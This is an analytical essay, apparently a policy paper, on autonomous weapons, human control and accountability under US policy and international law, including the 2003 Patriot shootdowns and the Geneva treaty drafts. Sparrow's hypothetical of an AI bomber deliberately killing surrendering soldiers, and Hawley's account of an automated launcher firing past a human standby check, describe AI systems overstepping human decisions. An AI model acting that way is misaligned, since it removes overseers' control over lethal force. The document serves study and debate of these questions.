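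The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't bind it. The US does accept much of Article 57 as custom, the unwritten law that binds all states. In 1987 Michael Matheson, then deputy legal adviser at the State Department, said the United States supported the principle that forces take all practicable precautions to minimize incidental civilian harm. He also endorsed giving effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions "in planning and conducting attacks", including cancelling or suspending an attack based on new information.

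The American version therefore makes it a duty to stop an attack when feasible. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law similarly described a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, though the United States criticized that study's methods.

The phrase "becomes apparent" matters more, because on a literal reading the duty never arises if nobody is watching the district. It would be odd for the rule to bind only commanders who keep watch. Article 57 guards against this reading by opening with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and by requiring commanders to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A commander who could easily have kept a link to the weapon and chose not to would have a weak defense.

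Defenders can answer that the law has never required every weapon to be recallable. A gunner can't call back a shell, and the crews of older cruise missiles had no control over them after launch. This is a good answer for weapons that soon reach a place people have examined. A shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, so the gunner's information about the target hardly has time to become outdated. The answer gets weaker the longer a weapon searches for a target.

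### How fast a plan goes out of date

The planners' assessment becomes less reliable as time passes after launch. Suppose, for illustration, that they have established that no civilians are in the search area at launch, and that each hour there is a constant 2% chance that some will enter. The probability that none have entered after *t* hours is 0.98^t, which is 98% after one hour, 89% after six, and 62% after twenty-four.

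If the weapon is equally likely to find its target at any moment of that day, there is about a 79% chance that the picture will still be accurate at the time of the strike. If it is outdated, the proportionality assessment the commander relied on no longer describes the place where the weapon is operating. Civilians won't necessarily die as a result, because they may be at the other end of the district or the weapon may find nothing to attack.

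Planners can fix this by limiting the search to two and a half hours, which keeps the probability at about 95%. They could instead shrink the area. If civilians are equally likely to enter each quarter of the district, and do so independently, then searching one quarter for twenty-four hours is as safe by this measure as searching the whole district for six. They could also keep the ability to recall the weapon.

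| Invented arrangement | Chance that the picture holds, or that people stop the weapon |
|---|---|
| Whole district, 1 hour after launch | 98% |
| Whole district, 6 hours | 89% |
| Whole district, 24 hours | 62% |
| One quarter of the district, 24 hours | 89% |
| Whole district, 24 hours, with recall that works four times in five | 92% |
| Whole district, 24 hours, but the search ends unless staff look again and renew it every hour | At least 98% |

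Each safeguard has a different weakness. A time limit helps wherever the weapon searches, but the radar may be switched on ten minutes after the search ends. An area limit achieves almost nothing if the remaining quarter of the search area contains the road to the market. The ability to recall the weapon allows a long search over a wide area, but it requires someone to monitor the weapon, someone with authority to recall it, and a radio link that works despite enemy jamming.

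The constant 2% is the least realistic part of the example, because civilian movement follows patterns. People go to market in the morning, come home from the fields at dusk, and flee along certain roads when shelling starts. A planner who knows these habits can often gain more by choosing the right three hours than by cutting six hours to three. This supports the US position, since US guidance mentions adjusting both time and place. But war also disrupts habits, and the attack itself may cause movement that makes the plan wrong, as when people run towards a burning vehicle to help.

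### What a weapon out of contact can do

A weapon that has lost its communications link, or never had one, can't receive an order to stop. The directive's 2012 version forbade semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to choose new targets if communications failed. The 2023 version dropped that sentence, but a weapon meant to choose new targets in those conditions would count as autonomous and normally need senior approval.

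One remedy is to build the reasons for stopping into the weapon. The commander could load an instruction to break off whenever the camera detects more than three people within a hundred meters of the radar. This fits the American account well, because a person makes the legal judgment in advance and the weapon only applies a physical test. The instruction would often have spared the market. But the camera may not see people under awnings, and counting people is a crude substitute for weighing their lives against the radar's value that day. The instruction would also stop an attack when the only people near the radar were four enemy soldiers.

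Another remedy is to make the weapon's permission to attack expire unless staff renew it, for example every hour. If the link fails, the weapon then stops searching, whereas under a recall system it would keep attacking. Renewal protects civilians better, but it also gives the enemy an easy defense, since jamming the signal for an hour stops the weapon. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they expect jamming, so they will be reluctant to accept this. Their reluctance is understandable and may be a reason to accept more risk to civilians, but it doesn't show that the risk is absent.

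American policy is inconsistent on whether judgment in planning is enough. The directive applies ethical principles that require people to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI that shows unintended behavior. That requirement may not help when a weapon strikes a radar beside a crowded market, because the weapon may be behaving as its engineers intended. The White House went further in June 2026 by requiring that AI systems adopted for national security be controllable, meaning that people can watch what a system does and what results, and can step in to correct it. A weapon that spends the night out of contact doesn't easily fit that definition, regardless of how American delegates in Geneva view the word "control".

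In 2019 the United States compared autonomous weapons with anti-tank mines in a mountain pass, whose users don't know which tank will set them off. Mines are a precedent for leaving a weapon unattended, since they can wait for months and their use can be lawful. But governments have limited that wait rather than leave it to each commander's judgment. The United States has joined the mines protocol of the treaty under which the Geneva talks are held. The protocol requires scatterable anti-personnel mines to be built so that at least nine in ten destroy themselves within thirty days, and it has rules on recording and monitoring minefields. So the precedent supports using weapons that nobody watches, but with fixed limits. Directive 3000.09, which doesn't apply to mines, has no limits of that kind.

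### The wider loop

The Netherlands gave the most developed defense of planning-stage control. Two Dutch government advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, set it out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015), and Dutch diplomats presented it in Geneva in 2017. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching predefined criteria after a human decides to deploy it on the understanding that people can't stop the attack once it has begun.

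That definition rules out recall. The Dutch nonetheless held that people could keep meaningful control, because they remain in a "wider loop" around the weapon's cycle of sensing and firing. In that loop, they set the criteria for targets, choose the weapon, plan where and when to use it, and assess the likely civilian harm. If they do all this well, the attack may comply with the law even if no one intervenes at the end.

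This is close in substance to the US position, although the Dutch call it "meaningful human control" and the United States refuses to. Part of the dispute over that phrase is therefore about wording, since governments can agree that planning is enough but disagree about whether to call it control. Governments that demand control can also mean different things by it.

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini consider the wider loop too permissive. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they argue that human control must include a person who acts as a fail-safe to prevent a weapon's behavior from turning into an unlawful attack, keep someone legally answerable, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions that affect people's lives and property. A person whose role ends at activation is badly placed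 to act as a fail-safe, because the weapon may fail hours later.

They also reject the opposite rule, that a person must approve every shot, because it would rule out defenses such as Phalanx. Instead they grade human control by what the person does. At the high end, people select the target and start the attack themselves, or choose from targets that software suggests. At the next level down, software picks a target and a person must approve it. Below that, weapons attack by themselves under a supervisor who can abort. At the lowest level, weapons select and attack targets based on goals set in planning, with nobody involved afterwards. The radar search belongs at this level.

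Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require the most demanding kinds of control for every weapon. States could accept less only for exceptions they list in an international agreement, and only if they agree that the purposes of control would still be met. A gun that fires only at missiles approaching a ship is an obvious candidate for an exception.

This improves on the wider loop because it treats Phalanx and the radar search differently, and because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. Its defect is that it grades what the person does and not how quickly the plan goes out of date. A one-hour search for submarines in an empty stretch of ocean gets the same grade as a day-long search of a town, although the ocean search is much safer. States could list the ocean search as an exception, but only by agreement, and a group that needed years to settle its working definition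 would probably agree on few exceptions, and slowly. An American planner would say that commanders can judge such differences better than diplomats, which is surely true of the facts of a particular sea or town.

### How long can one attack last?

The duties of proportionality and precaution apply to "an attack", so what they require of commanders depends on how much that term covers. In a 2016 paper, *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 argued that the law requires people to make judgments about individual attacks. He worried that if commanders could treat a weapon's whole mission across a wide area and over many hours as a single attack, they could make one legal judgment where the law now requires several.

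Whether a commander judges proportionality for each strike or for a whole operation can change the result. In a hypothetical case, a weapon destroys four radars. Three stand in empty fields, and the fourth stands beside a market, where the blast kills twelve people. Judged alone, the fourth strike may well be excessive. If the commander treats the day's strikes as one attack, he weighs the twelve deaths against the loss of the enemy's whole radar network, and the total may look acceptable because the three harmless strikes add to the military advantage.

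It is sometimes legitimate to assess several strikes together. When some governments joined Additional Protocol I, they declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole and not only from isolated parts. A raid on four radars to open a corridor for aircraft is plausibly one attack, and the value of destroying each radar depends on destroying the others. But staff planning such a raid still examine each site and can leave one out. The commander who launches the searching weapon can't do that with the market radar, because nobody knows at launch that it is there.

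In its 2019 paper, the United States observed that these duties concern attacks, not the activation of weapons as such. One shot may be part of a larger attack, though the United States hasn't claimed that an attack can be any size. Switching a weapon on may not amount to an attack. This is plausible for Phalanx, which a crew may leave on for a whole watch without firing.

In the radar search, either starting point for the attack creates a difficulty. If the attack begins at activation, it lasts all day and covers the district, and the duty to cancel applies throughout, including the hours when nobody can cancel. If it begins only when the weapon finds a radar, the commander made every legal judgment before the attack, and no person makes any during it. The second reading also counts against the claim that the decision to attack was complete at launch. American officials could reply that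 the commander decides in advance on whatever attacks may follow, but they would then have to explain how the commander took precautions in "conducting" each of them.

A limit on area and time would provide most of what Moyes wants from the word "attack". If the search covers two square kilometers for one hour, it matters little whether lawyers call it one attack or four.

### Giving plans more weight

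People who accept that most human judgment must be exercised in planning have tried to make planning more demanding. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, addresses how commanders use these weapons in combat, under a responsible chain of human command. Combat use is the right place to add rules, because the directive requires close examination of weapons before they are fielded but mostly requires only "appropriate care" in the decision to activate them.

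Principles this general still depend on the commander's good sense. An officer can use them as a reminder to consider how a weapon will behave and who is answerable for using it, but they don't set a limit on how old the last photograph of the district may be, or when somebody must look again. Forces could add such limits to their rules of engagement for each weapon and theater, without waiting for a treaty. A rule that no search may continue more than three hours after the latest surveillance would be easy to write and to check afterwards.

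In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Conroy, writing as S. Kate Devitt, proposed a more exact approach called an "advance control directive". A commander would deliberate ahead of time and authorize what the weapon may do in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. The proposal is meant for operations that run too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which competent patients record which treatments they would want if they later can't speak for themselves.

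For the radar search, such a directive might permit attacks only between midnight and four, only on vehicles emitting the radar's signal, and only if the camera detects nobody within a hundred meters. It would expire at four. Writing it would make the commander think about what would change the decision, which launching the weapon alone doesn't do. Investigators could later compare the directive with what happened. It would also bring the American claim closer to the truth, because a commander who has considered radars beside crowds and ruled out attacking them has decided something about them.

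The medical comparison also shows the proposal's weaknesses. A doctor reading a patient's instructions at the bedside can ask the family what the patient would have wanted if the situation isn't the one described, whereas a weapon applies its instructions as written. The patient also consents to risks to his own body, while the commander accepts risks on behalf of people in the district who haven't agreed to them.

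A commander can reduce the first problem by writing more conditions, but the weapon's sensors must then detect whether each one is met. The weapon can check the time and perhaps use a camera to count people in the open. It is much harder to recognize that the tent beside the radar belongs to a field hospital that moved in after dark.

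## Who answers for a strike nobody intended

If the weapon destroys the radar and kills patients in that tent, their families will ask who is responsible. The commander didn't know about the hospital, the engineers had never heard of the district, and the weapon worked as designed. Both sides in Geneva think someone must answer for such a strike, and each thinks the other's account of the weapon makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

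### Why the United States insists on a tool

If governments had agreed that autonomous weapons make decisions, an officer facing an inquiry could argue that the weapon decided to hit the tent. That defense seems as weak as a driver blaming the car for speeding if the weapon is only a tool. American texts imply the worry that officers might blame the machine more often than they state it, as in the 2020 warning against thinking of a weapon as a person.

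In 2024 the United States told the UN Secretary-General that the use of autonomous weapons "does not provide a basis for excluding legal responsibility". A state answers for what its armed forces do with such weapons, and individuals answer for their own violations. An officer's responsibility depends on their role and authority, because nobody in a command carries out every duty.

The draft articles that the United States proposed with six allies turn this into a rule for designers. They would bar autonomous weapons designed to "conduct engagements that would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators" using them. This rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that a weapon is always just a tool. If people always answer for what their tools do, no engineer could build a weapon that breaks the rule, so it prohibits nothing. If an engineer could build one, nobody would be responsible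 for some of its engagements, which is what the critics fear.

The article makes more sense if it is aimed at weapons whose behavior no commander could reasonably foresee or limit, such as weapons that rewrite their own target profiles during a mission. Prohibiting those would be useful, but it would also mean accepting that responsibility depends on how engineers build a weapon and not only on the legal status of machines. As the United States summarized it, though, the article includes no test for when an engagement stops being the commander's responsibility.

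Other American proposals are more practical. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, recommends a clear chain of command, military discipline, rigorous testing and training, and written procedures that set a standard for judging an officer's conduct. The 2024 submission adds that weapons could make investigations easier by automatically logging their own operation. This is a real advantage because a soldier's memory of a firefight is less reliable than such a log.

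### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Robillard was answering, made the critics' moral case. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagined an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and it hasn't malfunctioned. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom we should try when a machine does it.

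He considered the programmers first. If they warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the buyer has accepted the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, its choices may reflect that experience more than its original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow thought this was fair as long as the machine was merely unpredictable. But he argued that if a machine really chose its own targets, the officer's orders would influence its actions without determining them. At some point it would become unfair to punish the officer for choices the officer didn't control. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since punishment requires something that can suffer.

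Sparrow's conclusion depends on the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that uses such machines therefore wrongs either the people it kills, by leaving nobody responsible, or the officer it blames. He compared the machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

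Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, used that comparison to argue against him. In their view, when children kill for the Lord's Resistance Army, a militia that has abducted and armed children in central Africa, the responsibility clearly lies with its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him. Even when the task is legitimate, an adult who lets a learner drive a car alone is negligent and has to answer for a crash. They held that people who send out a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible in the same way.

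This reply is convincing for reckless commanders but less so for careful ones, and Simpson and Müller accepted that a smaller gap in responsibility remains. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain load and certain weather, and if a once-in-300-years rain brings it down, perhaps nobody is to blame. A company that sells a malaria drug knows that it will make a few patients hallucinate. The company is responsible for selling the drug, but nobody is necessarily to blame if the benefits justify the risk. Simpson and Müller thought the moral question for weapons was whether they distribute such risks fairly, and they thought some weapons would.

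This view is hard to defend in the case of the four lorries in the invented search, because the drivers bear a risk and get nothing in return, whereas patients who take the drug are also protected against malaria. A defender would have to show that other ways of destroying the radars would put the drivers in at least as much danger.

Sparrow's argument doesn't yet apply to most real weapons. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and the bomber in his example has beliefs and desires that no current weapon has. The weapon that searches a district for radars doesn't fit his description, because it has no reasons for attacking a lorry. But its commander may still be faultless, and that is enough to raise a legal version of the problem.

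### Four kinds of responsibility

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) made the legal case, dividing personal accountability into criminal and civil. The group's *Making the Case* (2016) developed it in reply to critics. A crime consists of an act and a mental state, often intent. A commander who launches a weapon to kill civilians is a criminal, and so is a programmer who designs it for that purpose. But if the weapon unexpectedly attacks civilians, neither intended the attack, and perhaps neither could have foreseen it.

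Prosecutors can also charge superiors under the doctrine of command responsibility, which covers those who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. The doctrine is hard to apply to a weapon because a machine has no mental state, so it commits no crime for the commander to prevent, and the commander can't punish it afterwards. Even a commander who saw the danger might be unable to stop the weapon if communications had failed.

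Victims who sue face other obstacles. The US government is presumptively immune from civil suits, and its contractors are immune if they followed government specifications and didn't deliberately mislead the military. Suing from abroad is expensive, and proving that complicated software was defective requires experts.

American officials emphasize state responsibility, which is separate from all of these. A government is responsible when its forces break international law, whether or not a court could convict anyone.

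| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | What a prosecutor or claimant must show | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct criminal | Commander, operator or programmer | A criminal act and a guilty state of mind, usually intent or knowledge | Makes it easier for a strike to happen that nobody intended or foresaw |
| Command | A superior | A subordinate's crime that the superior should have prevented or punished | Removes the subordinate who could commit the crime |
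| State | The government | A breach of international law by its forces | Little, if there was a breach |
| Civil | The government or manufacturer | Usually a fault or defect, in a court that will hear the case | Makes defects harder to prove, though immunity blocks many claims anyway |

The gap is therefore mainly in criminal responsibility. Civil claims face serious obstacles, but a family whose house was destroyed by an ordinary bomb faces most of them too. The American answer is strongest on state responsibility, which largely still applies, although a government whose commander took every feasible precaution may argue that an honest mistake broke no rule. Human Rights Watch also rightly points out that compensation alone does less than a finding of responsibility, which assigns blame and recognizes that the victims were wronged.

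In an April 2016 statement to the Geneva talks, Human Rights Watch explained the lack of direct criminal responsibility by saying that "the robot, not a human, made the decision". The United States wants to deny accused officers exactly this excuse, and a defense lawyer could quote the statement. Human Rights Watch also didn't need this explanation. A conviction is difficult because the commander lacked intent or knowledge, which would be just as true if everyone agreed that the weapon was a tool. For the same reason, a driver whose brakes fail without warning isn't guilty of murder, even though the car made no decision.

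For the same reason, the American description doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a strike. It removes one excuse and leaves the more common ones, such as "I didn't know" and "I followed the procedure".

The strength of these excuses depends on what people knew before launch. If an officer launched the original search expecting its four wrong strikes, a prosecutor could argue that the attack was indiscriminate, and the officer couldn't claim to be surprised. An officer who honestly relied on a much lower error rate, measured in a different landscape, would have a better defense. Good testing therefore narrows the accountability gap, as the United States argues, but officers may have a defense if poor testing left them unaware of the real error rate.

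The American requirement of due diligence would cover some of this ignorance. But failing to be diligent can breach the law of war without being a war crime. The military can still discipline people for negligence in those cases, but only if someone in the chain of command chooses to.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents involving the Patriot air-defense system early in the Iraq war show what happens to responsibility in practice. The Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

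On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply, so they launched. The missile killed both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

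The battery's crew could check very little in that minute. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the aircrew had no warning of it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had only a radio relay through a neighboring unit and couldn't see the wider airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

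The inquiry also faulted the criteria programmed into the computer, which covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

American investigators found no negligence by the crew. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the soldiers had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and that nobody had faced charges or discipline. The British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

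Eleven days after the Tornado, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described the official findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command center, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident. According to the Post, the command center then ordered two missiles launched.

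*Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, gives a different account of that order. It says that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. When interference produced a false missile track, the officer directing the battle ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired by itself. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on White's jet.

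A passage from the official summary supports Hawley's version, though the available source is an unofficial copy of a news report, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. According to the passage, the command center ordered the battery "to launch status", and someone violated the procedures for obtaining that status. Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, and White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, told the Post that he didn't hold the soldiers responsible.

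"The weapon executed a human decision" is a tolerable description of the Tornado case, since a crew decided to fire and the missile hit the object they had fired at. But the description leaves out why they fired at a friendly aircraft. They meant to destroy an anti-radiation missile, and they mistook the aircraft for one because of criteria that other people had written with other enemies in mind.

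If Hawley is right, the US argument describes White's death badly, because the officer hadn't decided to fire. His commanders had put the launchers on standby so that a person would have to decide first, and automatic mode bypassed that check. One could say that whoever selected automatic mode had decided in advance that the system would fire once a launcher was ready, but that would attribute the shot to a human setting whose effect the people in charge that night didn't want. If the Post's account of the order is right instead, the case resembles the Tornado's.

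Patriot's record in that war follows the same arithmetic as the radar search. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. American Patriot units also engaged two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 flights but 18% of the units' eleven engagements. The board described the system's operation as largely automatic and recommended "more operator involvement and control", though American diplomats later objected to control as a general standard.

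Blame for these deaths extends beyond the crews. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army, reported that operational tests had shown that the system misclassified some objects, but that operator training never covered this. Hawley traced the crews' mistakes to choices made years earlier by software engineers, trainers and commanders. The Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

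This is awkward for the American argument, which credits designers, testers and planners with the judgment that makes a strike a human decision. Much of the failure in 2003 was theirs, but the official announcements mention no penalty for any of them. The soldiers at the consoles, who had the least time to think, came closest to being punished.

The shootdowns also pose a problem for Human Rights Watch's argument. People could have stopped both engagements, yet nobody was punished, so keeping a person at the controls doesn't ensure that anyone will be held responsible. The cases don't test the law of war crimes either, because a mistaken attack on one's own side isn't normally a war crime.

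The two militaries did answer in a weaker sense, by finding out what had happened and changing some of its causes. British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witnesses from both countries, and they made twelve recommendations. The US Army added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the system, but Hawley found in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests. The family of a lorry driver killed behind enemy lines could expect a much less thorough investigation, because the army that fired might never reach the wreck.

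### Killing without considering the person

Some people object to autonomous weapons even when there is no mistake to investigate. Suppose the weapon finds the radar in an empty field and kills its crew of three, all soldiers. The strike is lawful and just what the commander wanted, but nobody considered those three people before the weapon killed them.

Human Rights Watch holds that letting weapons make life-and-death decisions is wrong in itself. Its April 2025 report, quoted by Common Dreams, describes the objection from dignity as "not focused on the systems generating the wrong outcomes", so the objection would stand even if the weapons never erred. Bonnie Docherty, who wrote the report, argues that such weapons can't value human life or feel the compassion that sometimes restrains a soldier, and that they dehumanize people by reducing these decisions to software and data points.

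Sparrow's idea of respect is less demanding than Human Rights Watch's. He wrote that we owe it to an enemy that someone should accept responsibility for the decision to take his life, and that otherwise we treat him like vermin. In his view, the dead soldier's relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. A commander could meet this standard by telling them, "I ordered an attack on the radars, and he was operating one." This answer wouldn't satisfy Human Rights Watch, because it comes after the killing and describes a decision about radars.

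The dignity objection bears directly on the American argument, which leaves out the individual members of the target class. If only the outcome matters, this omission is harmless whenever a closer look at them would have changed nothing, but on the dignity view the omission is itself the wrong.

Artillery is an obvious problem for that view. Gunners shell a trench without knowing who is in it, and the F-16 pilot bombed a compound through cloud without seeing anyone. Very few soldiers killed by bombardment have had an enemy consider them as individuals. If dignity requires such consideration, much of modern war violates it, not only autonomous weapons. Supporters of the objection can answer that someone at least considered that trench on that day, and could have held fire on learning that its occupants wanted to surrender. This is a real difference, but considering a place and a situation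 is still less than considering a person.

Mines, which the United States has compared to autonomous weapons, are a closer parallel. But Sparrow cited anti-personnel mines as an example of the wrong he had in mind, since nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and most countries have joined a 1997 treaty that bans them. Governments have been more tolerant of mines that only vehicles set off. The dignity objection would be easier to defend if it were similarly limited to weapons whose target profiles describe people. It would then hardly apply to a weapon that targets radar vehicles, even though there are people inside them.

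For American officials, the most important reply is that these weapons may save civilians. The United States told the Secretary-General in 2024 that new restrictions could hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that put civilians in more danger. It suggested that AI could identify targets more accurately, choose a point of impact that does less damage around the target, and tell commanders where civilians are. Autonomous defenses might also let commanders wait and gather information before they shoot back. If so, civilians who survive because of better sensors have little reason to regret that no human thought about them, and insisting on human consideration could lead to more deaths.

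Patriot provides some evidence for the benefits of automation. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, eight successfully and one probably so, and that none of the nine caused coalition casualties or damage. Those engagements left too little time for people to control each step. But Patriot protected mostly soldiers, and its targets were missiles, so its record provides little evidence about whether a weapon that searches a populated district would spare the people who live there.

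The comparison with "dumb" weapons also makes the American case look stronger than it is, because an army that gives up the searching weapon can still use guided ones. An officer can choose a vehicle through a drone's camera and fire a guided missile at it. That officer would have most of the benefits on the American list, including better identification, better aim and better knowledge of where civilians are. The humanitarian argument for letting the weapon select its own targets needs evidence that doing so kills fewer civilians than giving the same sensors and missiles to a person, and the 2024 submission contains no such comparison. If that evidence did appear, supporters of the dignity objection would have to explain to the families of the additional victims why human consideration justified those deaths.

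## What the argument does to the proposed international rules

The American argument affects the rules that governments are drafting in Geneva mainly through disputes over wording. If an autonomous weapon makes no decision to use force, a rule that people must control the decision adds nothing, because people already made it before launch. The rule might even mislead officers into thinking that someone has to steer the weapon or approve each shot. But if the weapon determines which radar it hits, when it strikes and who is nearby at the time, the rule would require commanders to limit how much the weapon can determine.

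American delegates rarely state this inference explicitly. They usually argue that existing law doesn't require human control and that governments interpret the phrase differently. They came closest at an online meeting in May 2025, when they criticized a background paper for referring to weapons that distinguish or apply proportionality, arguing that only the person using a weapon has to comply with those requirements. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the campaign group Article 36 raised a similar objection, although it favors a rule requiring human control.

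Britain accepts the American premise that autonomous weapons make no decisions, but it still supports a text that requires control. "It is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human," the British delegate said in August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, before endorsing the text. The delegate reasoned that states control their weapons to make sure that the law is respected. This reply is sound, because a law can regulate a machine that makes no decisions. For example, a safety law can require a chainsaw to have a brake on its chain.

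### Which weapons the rules would cover

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, began each draft with a description of the weapons it covered. A weapon that fits the description is subject to the prohibitions and limits that follow, but fitting it doesn't by itself make the weapon illegal.

| Draft | Words in dispute | Who wanted them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "select and engage a target", without "identify" | Austria, Brazil, Ireland and the Red Cross defended the shorter version |
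| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | Israel, Singapore, South Korea and the United States had asked for "identify" |
| June 2026 | An exemption if users determine "the specific target or group of targets" | Turkey defended it most firmly |
| 31 August 2026 | "with lethal force" and "the moment of engagement" | The United States, India and others on force; Brazil on timing |
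| 4 September 2026 | "is capable of" | Britain, Pakistan, Russia and the United States had asked for the similar word "can" |

The United States said that loitering munitions can generally identify a target, and that adding the word "identify" would usefully exclude old mines that explode on contact. Austria said that adding it would exclude all but one of the five loitering munitions among the chair's examples. The two delegations evidently meant different things by the word.

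The December draft of the GGE on LAWS restored "identify" but added that a weapon still counts if a person "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Under that wording, a government can't exempt a weapon on the ground that people fixed its target profile beforehand. Cameroon's delegate later applied the same reasoning to control, arguing that designing and programming a weapon doesn't by itself give people meaningful control when the weapon uses force (United Nations transcript).

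The United States accepted the principle, and in August 2026 its delegate offered to state that a weapon is not exempt just because people set its criteria. The delegate also spoke of "the criteria applied by the system to determine whether to engage a target". On this wording, the system determines whether to engage by applying criteria that people set, which is close to what the critics have argued all along.

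The June exemption was meant mainly for ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, but Brazil's delegate thought it too wide. A commander might know of one enemy radar that is switched off, and send a weapon to circle nearby until the radar transmits, perhaps ten hours later. The weapon would be exempt because a person picked the target, even though a crowd might have gathered around the radar by then. Brazil proposed exempting a weapon only if its users also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

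The chair proposed "the moment of engagement" instead. Singapore objected that nobody can know exactly when a missile or torpedo will reach a moving target. Turkey complained that the extra condition would bring loitering munitions under the rules, which is roughly what Brazil intended. Britain preferred "circumstances". The United States suggested "the timing of the attack", explaining that what matters is that planners are "actively considering the timing element".

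The American wording would probably exempt the weapon with the ten-hour wait, because a commander who had considered and accepted the wait could claim to have determined the timing of the attack. Brazil's wording would probably cover it, because nobody can determine at noon who will be near the radar at ten that night. According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair read out the agreed understandings of the final paragraph on the last day, he explained what a specific group of targets was but mentioned no condition about time.

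He did record that whether the rules cover a weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. China had wanted to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", which would have left out the radar-hunting weapon because it was designed to destroy equipment. In den Bosch had answered with the example of the 88-millimeter gun, which armies built to shoot at aircraft and then found to be their best weapon against tanks.

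### Judgment, control and the order of the words

The draft of May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States replied that this was a new term, that no treaty or customary rule requires it, and that the group should spell out existing duties and specific measures for meeting them. Israel and Russia also opposed the phrase.

Britain's delegate conceded that IHL doesn't expressly require human control, but said people can't ensure that they comply with the law unless they can make informed judgments about using a weapon and control its effects. Brazil's delegate agreed, and called the phrase an elegant way to recognize that the control people need varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission. The United States had complained that governments understood the words differently, and Brazil answered that it was the delegations' job to make them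 clear.

The United States is right about existing law, and Australia agreed, though it accepted the phrase as a compromise. But existing law is a weak reason to leave the phrase out of a new instrument, because governments negotiate such instruments partly to add rules. Austria pointed out that they had done so for cluster munitions. The better American objection, which South Korea shared, is that the phrase is vague.

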